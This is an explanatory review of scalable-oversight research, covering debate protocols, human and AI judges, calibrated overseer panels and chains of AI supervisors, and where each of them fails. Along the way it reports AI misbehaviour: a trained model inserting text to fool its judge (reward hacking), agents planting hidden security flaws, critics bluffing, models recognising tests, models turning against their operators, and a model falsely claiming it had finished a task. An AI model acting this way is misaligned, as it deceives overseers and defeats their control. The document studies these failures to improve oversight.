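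Suppose a drug appears to work in two thirds of its studies. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of error, the chance that the majority is wrong is therefore at most 4%. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, so even a 0.1% chance of error in each step could be enough to invalidate it.

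Bob can defeat a fragile argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its parts, even if the argument is correct. The method errs on the side of safety by rejecting such arguments, and an honest Alice can avoid these false rejections only if she can find a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and save prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

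Stable arguments also make training practical. If each of six rounds has ten subclaims, a Bob who guesses would need about a million debates to catch one flaw. With a ρ of 4, a useful training signal requires on the order of 4<sup>6</sup> debates, or about 4,000.

The guarantee is only that training rewards Alice for answering correctly on most questions. The judge may still reach the wrong verdict in any particular debate. That is enough for training a system in a low-stakes setting, but a developer deciding whether to approve one irreversible action needs a stronger guarantee.

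### A judge who is wrong on some questions

These theorems treat the human judge's final answers as correct. In May 2025, Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed a way to relax that assumption. He supposes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Here ε refers to the judge's error rate, not the system's as in earlier sections.

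In his version, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds whichever questions Bob chooses and however he answers them. The judge's real mistakes are one of the sets of changes Bob could make, so they can't make a false argument win.

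For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's argument is a chain of 20 essential points, Bob can win by overruling the judge on any one of them. If she has 300 separate pieces of evidence and needs a majority of them, Bob can remove 100, but she still wins with the other 200. If ε were 2%, he could remove 200 and she would lose.

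Like prover-estimator debate, the rule favours arguments with plenty of independent support. It may be too severe on narrow subjects. In the online discussion of the proposal, a commenter imagined replacing the human judge with an infallible source of answers about whether any computer program will eventually stop. Bob could overrule every answer relevant to the program under debate, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice could win only by proving her case without the source. Similarly, if questions about one encryption method make up less than 1% of the total, Bob can overrule the judge on the entire subject.

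### The debaters choose the questions

An error rate of 1% means little unless we know which questions it covers. People might be right about nearly all the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might lead them to kinds of questions they rarely see. Suppose questions are either familiar or strange, with the following invented figures.

| | Judge's error rate | Share of ordinary questions | Share of questions in debates |
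|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 0.5% | 99% | 20% |
| Strange questions | 50% | 1% | 80% |
| **All questions** | | **Judge wrong on 1%** | **Judge wrong on 40%** |

The judge is equally good in both columns. The error rate is 40 times higher in debates only because the debaters have changed the mix of questions.

Irving points out that a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make debate safe. It also isn't obvious how to apply his rule. If Bob's 1% refers to ordinary questions, he can overrule the judge on every strange question, which blocks both true and false arguments that depend on those questions. If it refers to the questions that come up in debates, he can correct only 1% of the answers, while the judge is wrong on 40%. A developer can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the ordinary mix of questions.

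Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff each time a question comes up whether to overrule the judge. The developer could check on a sample of questions that Cliff doesn't overrule the judge too often. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate began, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

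### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide on a value for ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many of the most important questions, nobody has the true answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied that developers could sometimes get better answers by spending more, for instance by giving a team of experts much more time, and use those answers to estimate how often the ordinary judge is wrong. This would work only if they knew the right mix of questions. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system could no longer make progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

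Tuning ε in this way shows how many errors the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how many the judge makes. If the method stops being useful at an ε of 2% and the judge is wrong on 5% of the questions, the developer will choose a value below 2% and get no warning that it is too low. Expert panels also help less with a superintelligence, because the experts may share the judge's misconceptions.

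### What happens when people check an AI's answer

Experiments can show which errors people make when an AI knows more than they do, though they can't settle how people would judge a superintelligence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

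In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to an OpenAI model. Half of them also read arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Talking to the model raised overall accuracy from about 56% to 71%, which was still worse than always accepting its answers. People who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, the cases that matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

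The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received its suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Bonuses for correct answers in the later part of the study didn't prevent this. The researchers think people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims.

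A separate group of ten people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group is too small to show that people judge better without AI, but the result suggests that showing a supervisor the system's answer can cancel the benefit of the supervisor's time and effort.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That strategy stops working once the AI knows everything its supervisor does. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version, says that its negative results apply only to the simple methods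 tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

### Debates with human judges

Early trials of debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a story didn't make judges more accurate. Debate worked better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In a 2024 comparison, debate had no consistent advantage over letting AI judges answer on their own when the judges could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters passing on hidden information, rather than from judges getting better at spotting bad arguments.

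Carro, Mester and colleagues removed that advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected people or merely persuaded them.

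| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement is encouraging, and a single AI arguing for an answer gave no such benefit. But the judges who saw a debate started out worse than chance. Random guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%, so part of the 16-point improvement may mean little. A judge who is right 58% of the time is also far from reliable. Keeping only the verdicts in which people were at least 85% confident raised accuracy to 75%, but left just over a quarter of all verdicts.

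Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style chosen to exploit a common bias. This moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers picked debates in which the style swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in other debates. They also instructed the debaters to use these styles, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce them.

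Changing the speaking order made a larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer can cancel out that bias by running each debate in both orders. Rhetoric is harder to correct for, because only 30% of the participants could tell which side was using the biased style. Those who could tell were less likely to favor that side.

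### Debates with AI judges

People can't judge every debate in training, so AI models would probably judge most of them. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Sang and colleagues' small judge also did slightly worse after debates.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the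 judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less checking once it had the critic's opinion.

Where debate helped, it reduced false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. This reduction is especially useful because false approvals usually do more damage in training. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, which fits poorly with a theory in which debaters narrow a question down over many rounds.

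These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model, which is a much harder test of the judge. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every answer. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

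| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Staying at the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Debate also made up for some of the judge's weakness. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations, but letting the other side reply brought accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level.

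The benefit depended on a word limit for critics. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, whether the answers were right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, training through debate will probably teach models to fool the judge. But a limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Even when the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned slowly.

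So far, debate seems able to make a moderately weak judge good enough for problems with definite answers. It hasn't been shown to work when the judge is much less capable than the debaters. The judge and debaters in DeepMind's experiment were models from the same family, and the judge was initially slightly better at the problems than the model it was training.

### Combining several flawed evaluators

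Another approach is to accept that each evaluator is unreliable and use many of them. Voting helped Carro's human judges, but AI judges often make the same mistakes as one another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-member jury from a pool of five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. In Carro's experiments, discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models, but not of panels made up of copies of one model.

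Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that Overman and Bayati (2026) propose in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, doesn't require the evaluators to be right on average. It uses their scores to decide how cautious an AI agent should be, then adjusts the caution according to what goes wrong. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, one of which must be a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several overseers score each action, and the method adds up how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. If this total is Δ and the action's value to the agent is *U*, the agent takes the action with the highest

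*U* − λΔ

where λ is the level of caution. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the overseers. When λ is high enough, it always chooses the fallback. After each action, the method updates the level of caution:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action turned out harmful and 0 if it didn't, α is the harm rate the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With an α of 5% and an η of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, which keeps the long-run harm rate at one in 20.

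Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the solutions, each seeing only four other files from the project.

| Accepted harm rate (α) | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
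|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stayed near or below the target, even though the overseers were weaker than the agent and knew little about each project. But at a target of 5%, the agent solved only slightly more problems than if it had always used the fallback, and about half as many as it did without oversight.

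Poor overseers don't break the guarantee, because the agent becomes more cautious whenever they let too much harm through. But somebody has to recognise the harm afterwards. In the experiment, the researchers could do this because they knew which solutions contained a planted flaw. Overman and Bayati show that the method still works when reports of harm are delayed or contain random mistakes. But if people consistently fail to notice one kind of harm, the method counts those actions as harmless and the agent becomes less cautious. The method therefore requires people to judge actions correctly in hindsight rather than in advance. That is often much easier when a superhuman system is bounded, but may not be when the system can hide what it has done.

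### Why a long-run average stops being enough

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the total harm after *T* actions:

number of harmful actions ≤ α*T* + (λ* − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1

where λ<sub>0</sub> is the starting level of caution and λ* is the level at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The term α*T* is the harm the developer has agreed to accept. The rest is harm that may occur while the method is learning how cautious to be. With a λ<sub>0</sub> of 0, a λ* of 0.9 and an η of 0.3, it comes to four harmful actions.

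For the online shop's refund system, four extra mistakes are trivial because they add only 0.04 percentage points to the average over 10,000 decisions. But the limit offers no protection when a single action can be fatal. Even if the developer sets α at one in a million, the limit still permits four harmful actions, and the method becomes more cautious only after the first.

The developer could instead start with λ one full adjustment above λ*, which reduces the learning term to zero. But each harmless action lowers λ by only one millionth of an adjustment, so the agent would have to take the fallback action a million times before it could do anything else. The developer would also need to know λ* in advance.

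Overman and Bayati accept that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement checks on individual actions. With a superintelligence, those checks would have to detect a fatal action before it happened.

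## Chains of supervisors: each AI generation checking the next

In nested oversight, people supervise only the first system in a chain, so they might never have to judge a superintelligence themselves. Once they have good reason to trust that system, it supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Because no supervisor is far less capable than the system it checks, each might need to be no more reliable than people would have to be to supervise a bounded superhuman system. But trust in the last system depends on every supervisor before it.

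### Handing supervision on

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes an early template for chains of AI supervisors, iterated distillation and amplification, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed in 2018. A person splits a hard task into easier pieces and gives them to copies of a weak AI, so together they can do more than the person could alone. Developers then train a new AI to do what the team did, and the person uses copies of the new AI for still harder tasks. A person directs every round, so in principle everything the AI learns comes from human supervision.

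Sang and colleagues take the person out. In the second phase of their roadmap, which covers progress toward superintelligence, they propose "recursive weak-to-strong generalization":

1. People and their AI assistants train a general superhuman model.
2. The strongest model that counts as aligned becomes the "automated alignment evaluator".
3. The evaluator's judgements train a stronger model.
4. Developers use the stronger model to update the evaluator, and the cycle repeats.

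The evaluator improves along with the systems it judges, so it is never more than one generation behind them. Sang and colleagues would also make the training tasks harder with each generation, ideally as hard as the strongest current model can manage.

They tested only the first phase, so the recursion is still a proposal. Their argument for short steps rests on the GPT-2 experiments, where larger students gained less from a better teacher. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also supports short steps, since its training method improved a 7-billion-parameter model more with a teacher of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. But larger students also tended to gain more, and in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments a wider gap between teacher and student helped on some tasks. Short steps are a sensible choice, but nobody has shown that they work through the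 whole chain.

The weak point is the second step in the list, because somebody has to decide that a model is aligned before it can become the evaluator. People can do this for the first model, but the ninth model may be the only judge able to follow the tenth's work.

### Ten steps at 99%

Suppose each supervisor in a chain has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and a single failure ruins the chain. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten steps of a ten-step chain succeed is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90.4%. For the whole chain to have a 99.9% chance of success, each step would need to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

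| Steps | Overall success at 99% per step | Needed per step for 99.9% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.98% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 99.998% |

These figures are not supervisor error rates. A supervisor that misjudges one output in twenty might still train a trustworthy successor if its errors are random and training averages them away, but a supervisor that misjudges one in a million might fail if that output shows that the successor is dangerous.

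With a chain of supervisors, people no longer have to judge millions of superhuman outputs, but they have to be almost certainly right about one system, and each later system has to be almost certainly right about its successor.

As with actions that could each be fatal, the risk is lower when failures cluster. If a single blind spot makes either every step fail or none, the chain fails only 1% of the time. However, a shared blind spot also means that no later system will detect and repair the mistake. If the developers caught and repaired nine in ten failures before moving on, the chance of failure per step would drop to 0.1%, and ten steps would succeed 99% of the time.

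The chain's reliability also depends on whether the steps get harder. If the first step fails 0.1% of the time and the failure rate doubles at each step, the first five all succeed 97% of the time, but all ten succeed only 28% of the time. A developer who had seen five steps succeed would have little warning of the later failures. Some evidence suggests that supervision could get less reliable at each step, since AI judges in the survey by Gupta and Joshi caught fewer wrong answers when stronger models had written them. But those judges stayed the same while the models improved, whereas the judges in a chain are meant to improve too.

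### Treating supervision as a contest

The 99% in this calculation is an assumption. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the figure instead by treating supervision as a game between two models. One plays the supervisor, the other plays a system that wants to get past it, and one of them wins each game.

They measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the supervisor has a rating of *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent a rating of *E*<sub>H</sub>, the supervisor's chance of winning is

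*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

A supervisor wins half its games against an opponent with the same rating, one in eleven when it is 400 points behind, and ten in eleven when it is 400 points ahead.

Each model has a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also has a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't really play, and extra ability makes no difference. Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line with general ability until it reaches a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

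If a supervisor can reach the ceiling of perfect play, an opponent gains nothing from being smarter, even if it is superintelligent. A program that checks mathematical proofs is roughly in this position. A chain of supervisors is needed for tasks that have no such ceiling, or one far above human ability.

To model a chain, Engels and colleagues divide the total gap in general ability into *n* equal steps. The first supervisor faces a system one step above it. That system, now trusted, supervises one a step higher, and so on. Every contest must go the supervisor's way, so the overall chance of success is the product

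*P*(*n*) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

In one example, the final system is 500 points above the first supervisor in general ability and 300 points above it in skill at the game. Both slopes are 1, so an extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. A supervisor facing a system of equal ability would therefore be 200 points ahead, which means the game favours supervisors. With *n* equal steps, each opponent leads its supervisor by 500/*n* − 200 points in skill at the game.

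| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | −100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Two steps are best, and they are only slightly better than one. Shorter steps make each contest easier, but the supervisor's lead can never exceed the 200 points the game gives it. The supervisor's chance of winning each contest therefore stays below 76% however small the steps are, and a long chain of contests is almost certain to fail.

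For all ten steps to succeed 99.9% of the time, each supervisor would need a lead of about 1,600 points over the system it judges. Since that system is 50 points more able than its supervisor, the game would have to give supervisors an advantage of about 1,650 points, not 200. A chain therefore needs a method of supervision that lets a supervisor beat an equally capable opponent nearly every time, and dividing the gap into smaller steps can't supply that advantage.

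Even with such a method, dividing the gap into more steps helps only up to a point. Engels and colleagues show that when the game heavily favours supervisors, the best number of steps approaches the total gap in general ability times ln(10)/400. Each step is then about 174 points, so a gap of 500 calls for about three steps. If the opponent has the advantage even at equal ability, one big step appears to be best, because the supervisor would probably lose each extra contest.

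### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, fitted lines to their ratings, and used the lines to predict how well a chain would do with the best number of steps. The table gives the predictions for a total gap of 400 points.

| Game | The supervisor's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
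| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated story | 9.4% |

In Debate, the judge's predicted success rate is less than two percentage points better than chance. It is still far higher than the rates for the other games because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. Larger capability gaps generally lower the predicted success rates further.

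The slopes of the lines are more encouraging than the success rates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra general ability improved supervisors more than their opponents, so a chain in those games would become easier to maintain as the models became more capable. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the opponents more, but mainly because more of the stronger models' planted flaws worked. Supervisors were no less likely to catch a working flaw when a stronger model had written it.

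None of these figures estimates the risk from a real chain, because nobody ran one. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and multiplied the results, assuming that one step doesn't affect the next and that no model reaches a ceiling. They also prompted the models to act as opponents instead of training them to be hostile, and a model that plays an escaping AI in a story might not be able to escape. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of ability because it partly measures how pleasant people find a model's answers. A real supervisor would also have advantages missing from these games, such as thousands of judgements, repeated tests and access to the system's internal workings. The formula helps show what a chain requires, but the percentages come from particular games and fairly old models.

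Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to repeat the whole process. Suppose each round has a probability *p* of causing a permanent loss of control, and the rounds come at intervals of τ. The time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

*t*<sub>½</sub> = τ × log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

| Risk per round (*p*) | Half-life with one round a year | Half-life with one round a month |
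|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 58 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 5.7 years |
| 9.6% (ten steps at 99%) | 6.9 years | 7 months |

They call *p* the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the first nuclear test because he put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. Developers can also roughly double the half-life by halving the number of rounds, which doesn't require supervisors to judge any better.

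### Flaws that pass down the chain

Real steps affect one another because each system learns from the one before, and sometimes this reduces errors. Suppose people misjudge 20% of cases, with 18 points due to random errors and 2 to a misconception they all share. If each generation filters out 80% of its teacher's random errors but learns the misconception perfectly, the error rate falls to 5.6%, then 2.7%, then 2.1%. After that it stays just above 2%, because every later generation also learns the misconception.

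*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that an evaluator's blind spots may also grow with each round if developers update it using outputs it previously selected. Sang and colleagues' evaluator could have this problem because its updates come from models it trained.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that a model's safety could erode over successive rounds of learning from itself, even though the first model behaved safely and the feedback was harmless. The models stayed the same size throughout, so the result is only an analogy for a chain of increasingly capable systems.

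Developers can miss slow change if they compare each system only with its predecessor. Ten changes of 1.5% would each fall within a 2% limit but could add up to 15%. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving models, therefore measures drift from the first model. This works best for behaviour that should never change, such as accepting correction. It is less useful for new abilities, because later systems are supposed to differ and the first model has no good answer to compare with.

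When a system helps choose its own successor, developers can't assume that guarantees about the old system hold for the new one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says they must recheck the guarantees each time. Mathematicians have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor too complex for it to simulate, and have proved some results about idealised agents that modify themselves. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for language models over a long series of updates.

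### Leike's case for stopping below superintelligence

A chain might need only one or two human-supervised steps if the system at the end of them could work out how to align later systems. Jan Leike made this argument in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), under the heading "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He thinks that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that developers have the much easier job of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned well enough that they trust it with that research more than they trust themselves.

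Leike expects people to be able to supervise an automated researcher because it would work at roughly their level and in their own field. He adds that if people could work out how to align superintelligence at all, a human-level automated researcher could too.

His optimism comes partly from Anthropic's experience in 2025. The company's best overall measure of alignment was automated auditing, in which one model puts another into difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges the second model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scored much better on this measure than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. Simple changes to training essentially eliminated one serious fault, in which models acting as agents turned against the people they worked for. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. Some models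 could tell when they were being tested, though Anthropic's examination of their internal workings suggested that this explained only a small part of the improvement.

He also says that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, even though much of its scalable oversight work focused on them. Alignment research as a whole is such a task, but Leike argues that many parts of it are measurable. PGR measures progress in weak-to-strong training, and automated audits or attacks do so in other areas. AI researchers that lack judgement could compensate by trying many ideas and repeating the experiments with the best results. He says choices that depend on research taste take up only a small share of his team's time.

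### Misleading research without any intent to deceive

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan much like this one. Agent *N* and human researchers do the research needed to align Agent *N*+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent *N*+1 is not secretly pursuing its own aims. If that probability is high enough, Agent *N*+1 joins the research and helps assess Agent *N*+2.

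Bowkis and colleagues worry about a case where every agent is honestly doing its best and the research looks convincing, but the assessment is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that an agent with hidden aims could sabotage this work, or that the researchers could fail to find a solution and know that they had failed.

The trouble comes from research tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what a test shows about behaviour that nobody can safely observe. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and deliberately flawed models, and someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Agents that learn this task from people who do it badly will also do it badly, in ways those people tend to approve.

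Human researchers make such mistakes too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They eventually gave up the idea because experiments contradicted it, and in most sciences repeated testing corrects bad judgement this way. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because developers may not get a second try.

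AI agents' mistakes will probably be harder to find than people's. Agents may make errors that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. They also produce far more work for reviewers to read than people do. Later agents may rely on concepts that people can't follow, or invent their own measures of alignment. A flaw in such a measure would then affect all later research that used it.

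### Ten papers and nine judges

Ten papers that share an assumption, as in Bowkis and colleagues' example, could badly mislead a developer. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that the next agent is unsafe, and each paper reports a result that would be twice as likely if the agent were safe. If the papers are independent, the probability should fall to about one in 4,000. But if all ten depend on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it should fall only to 11%. In that case, a developer who counts them as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of about 450.

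Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody has a satisfactory way to combine such evidence. Debate and similar methods break a question into parts, but they don't account for how uncertainty about one part relates to uncertainty about another. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the result then depends on which papers it picks. As a possible remedy, they suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found, so that people have much less to read. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and the developer would score the new papers by how well it did.

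Using several different AI models as reviewers may not restore independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The main task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

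To find out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli measured how strongly the judges' mistakes coincided. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

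| | Panel of nine |
|---|---|
| Accuracy expected if errors were independent | About 94% |
| Actual accuracy | 72.0% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% |
| Error rate when all nine agreed | 9.1% |
| Expected error rate when all nine agreed | About 0.02% |

Unanimous agreement was wrong about 450 times as often as it would have been with independent judges. On two other sets of questions about language, and on a test of which chatbot answer was better, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and the best single judge beat it each time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

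Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The two most similar judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the judges were independent. Panels of people appeared to be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. People also had an advantage because their own majority defined the right answer.

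Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" were probably reasonable disagreements. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Every task was a choice between a few fixed answers, and models may be less alike when they review code or research. Panels can still be useful, since a developer often won't know which judge is best, but Kohli's result means that nine approvals should count for little more than two.

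A chain is likely to have a similar problem over time if each generation learns from much of the same data as the last and from the last generation's judgements. If one generation overlooks a mistake, its successors may well overlook it too.

### Testing the assumptions on each side

Leike's plan assumes that people will read the automated researcher's work. By October 2026 there was good evidence that many no longer did. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, writing as roon, who says that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's model read another's output, though people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August. This means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, which the person can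 do without understanding the work.

People might still be able to understand the work if they tried. Leike may be right that the capability gap is small for a human-level researcher. But the amount of work is a separate problem, because supervisors will miss mistakes in work they never check, even if they are capable of catching them.

Real AI systems may also never pass through a "human-level" stage. In spring 2026, Anthropic's models were already far faster than skilled researchers at optimising training programs, but the company still saw large gaps in their judgement about goals. An AI researcher that is superhuman at experiments but mediocre at interpreting them would produce a lot of impressive evidence and draw the wrong conclusions from it, which is close to what Bowkis and colleagues fear.

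Anthropic's April 2026 experiment supports Leike's reliance on measurable problems, although the researchers needed the right answers to catch agents exploiting the score. His point about research taste is weaker, because the time a decision takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a routine experiment contains many small judgements, such as what to test and how to present the result. A reader who replied to Leike's post made a similar objection, and also argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, which a few closely related models can't do. Kohli's measurements support this worry, and they also apply to automated auditing, where one AI model judges another.

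On the other side, Bowkis and colleagues rely more on argument than on measurement. They cite the finding that in 29% of attempts at an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. That is a serious fault, but developers were able to detect it, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Nobody has yet compared AI and human alignment research to see which contains more hidden mistakes.

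Their claim that alignment has no safe feedback also depends on the size of the steps between generations. In 2025 Anthropic found faults in its models, changed their training and released better ones, which is the kind of correction they say is missing. The claim is weak for a system whose failures are embarrassing or expensive, but it is strong if the first serious failure would be irreversible. Leike's plan needs good feedback only until the automated researcher is ready. After that, somebody still has to decide whether the researcher's solution will work on a superintelligence, and the objection applies fully to that decision.

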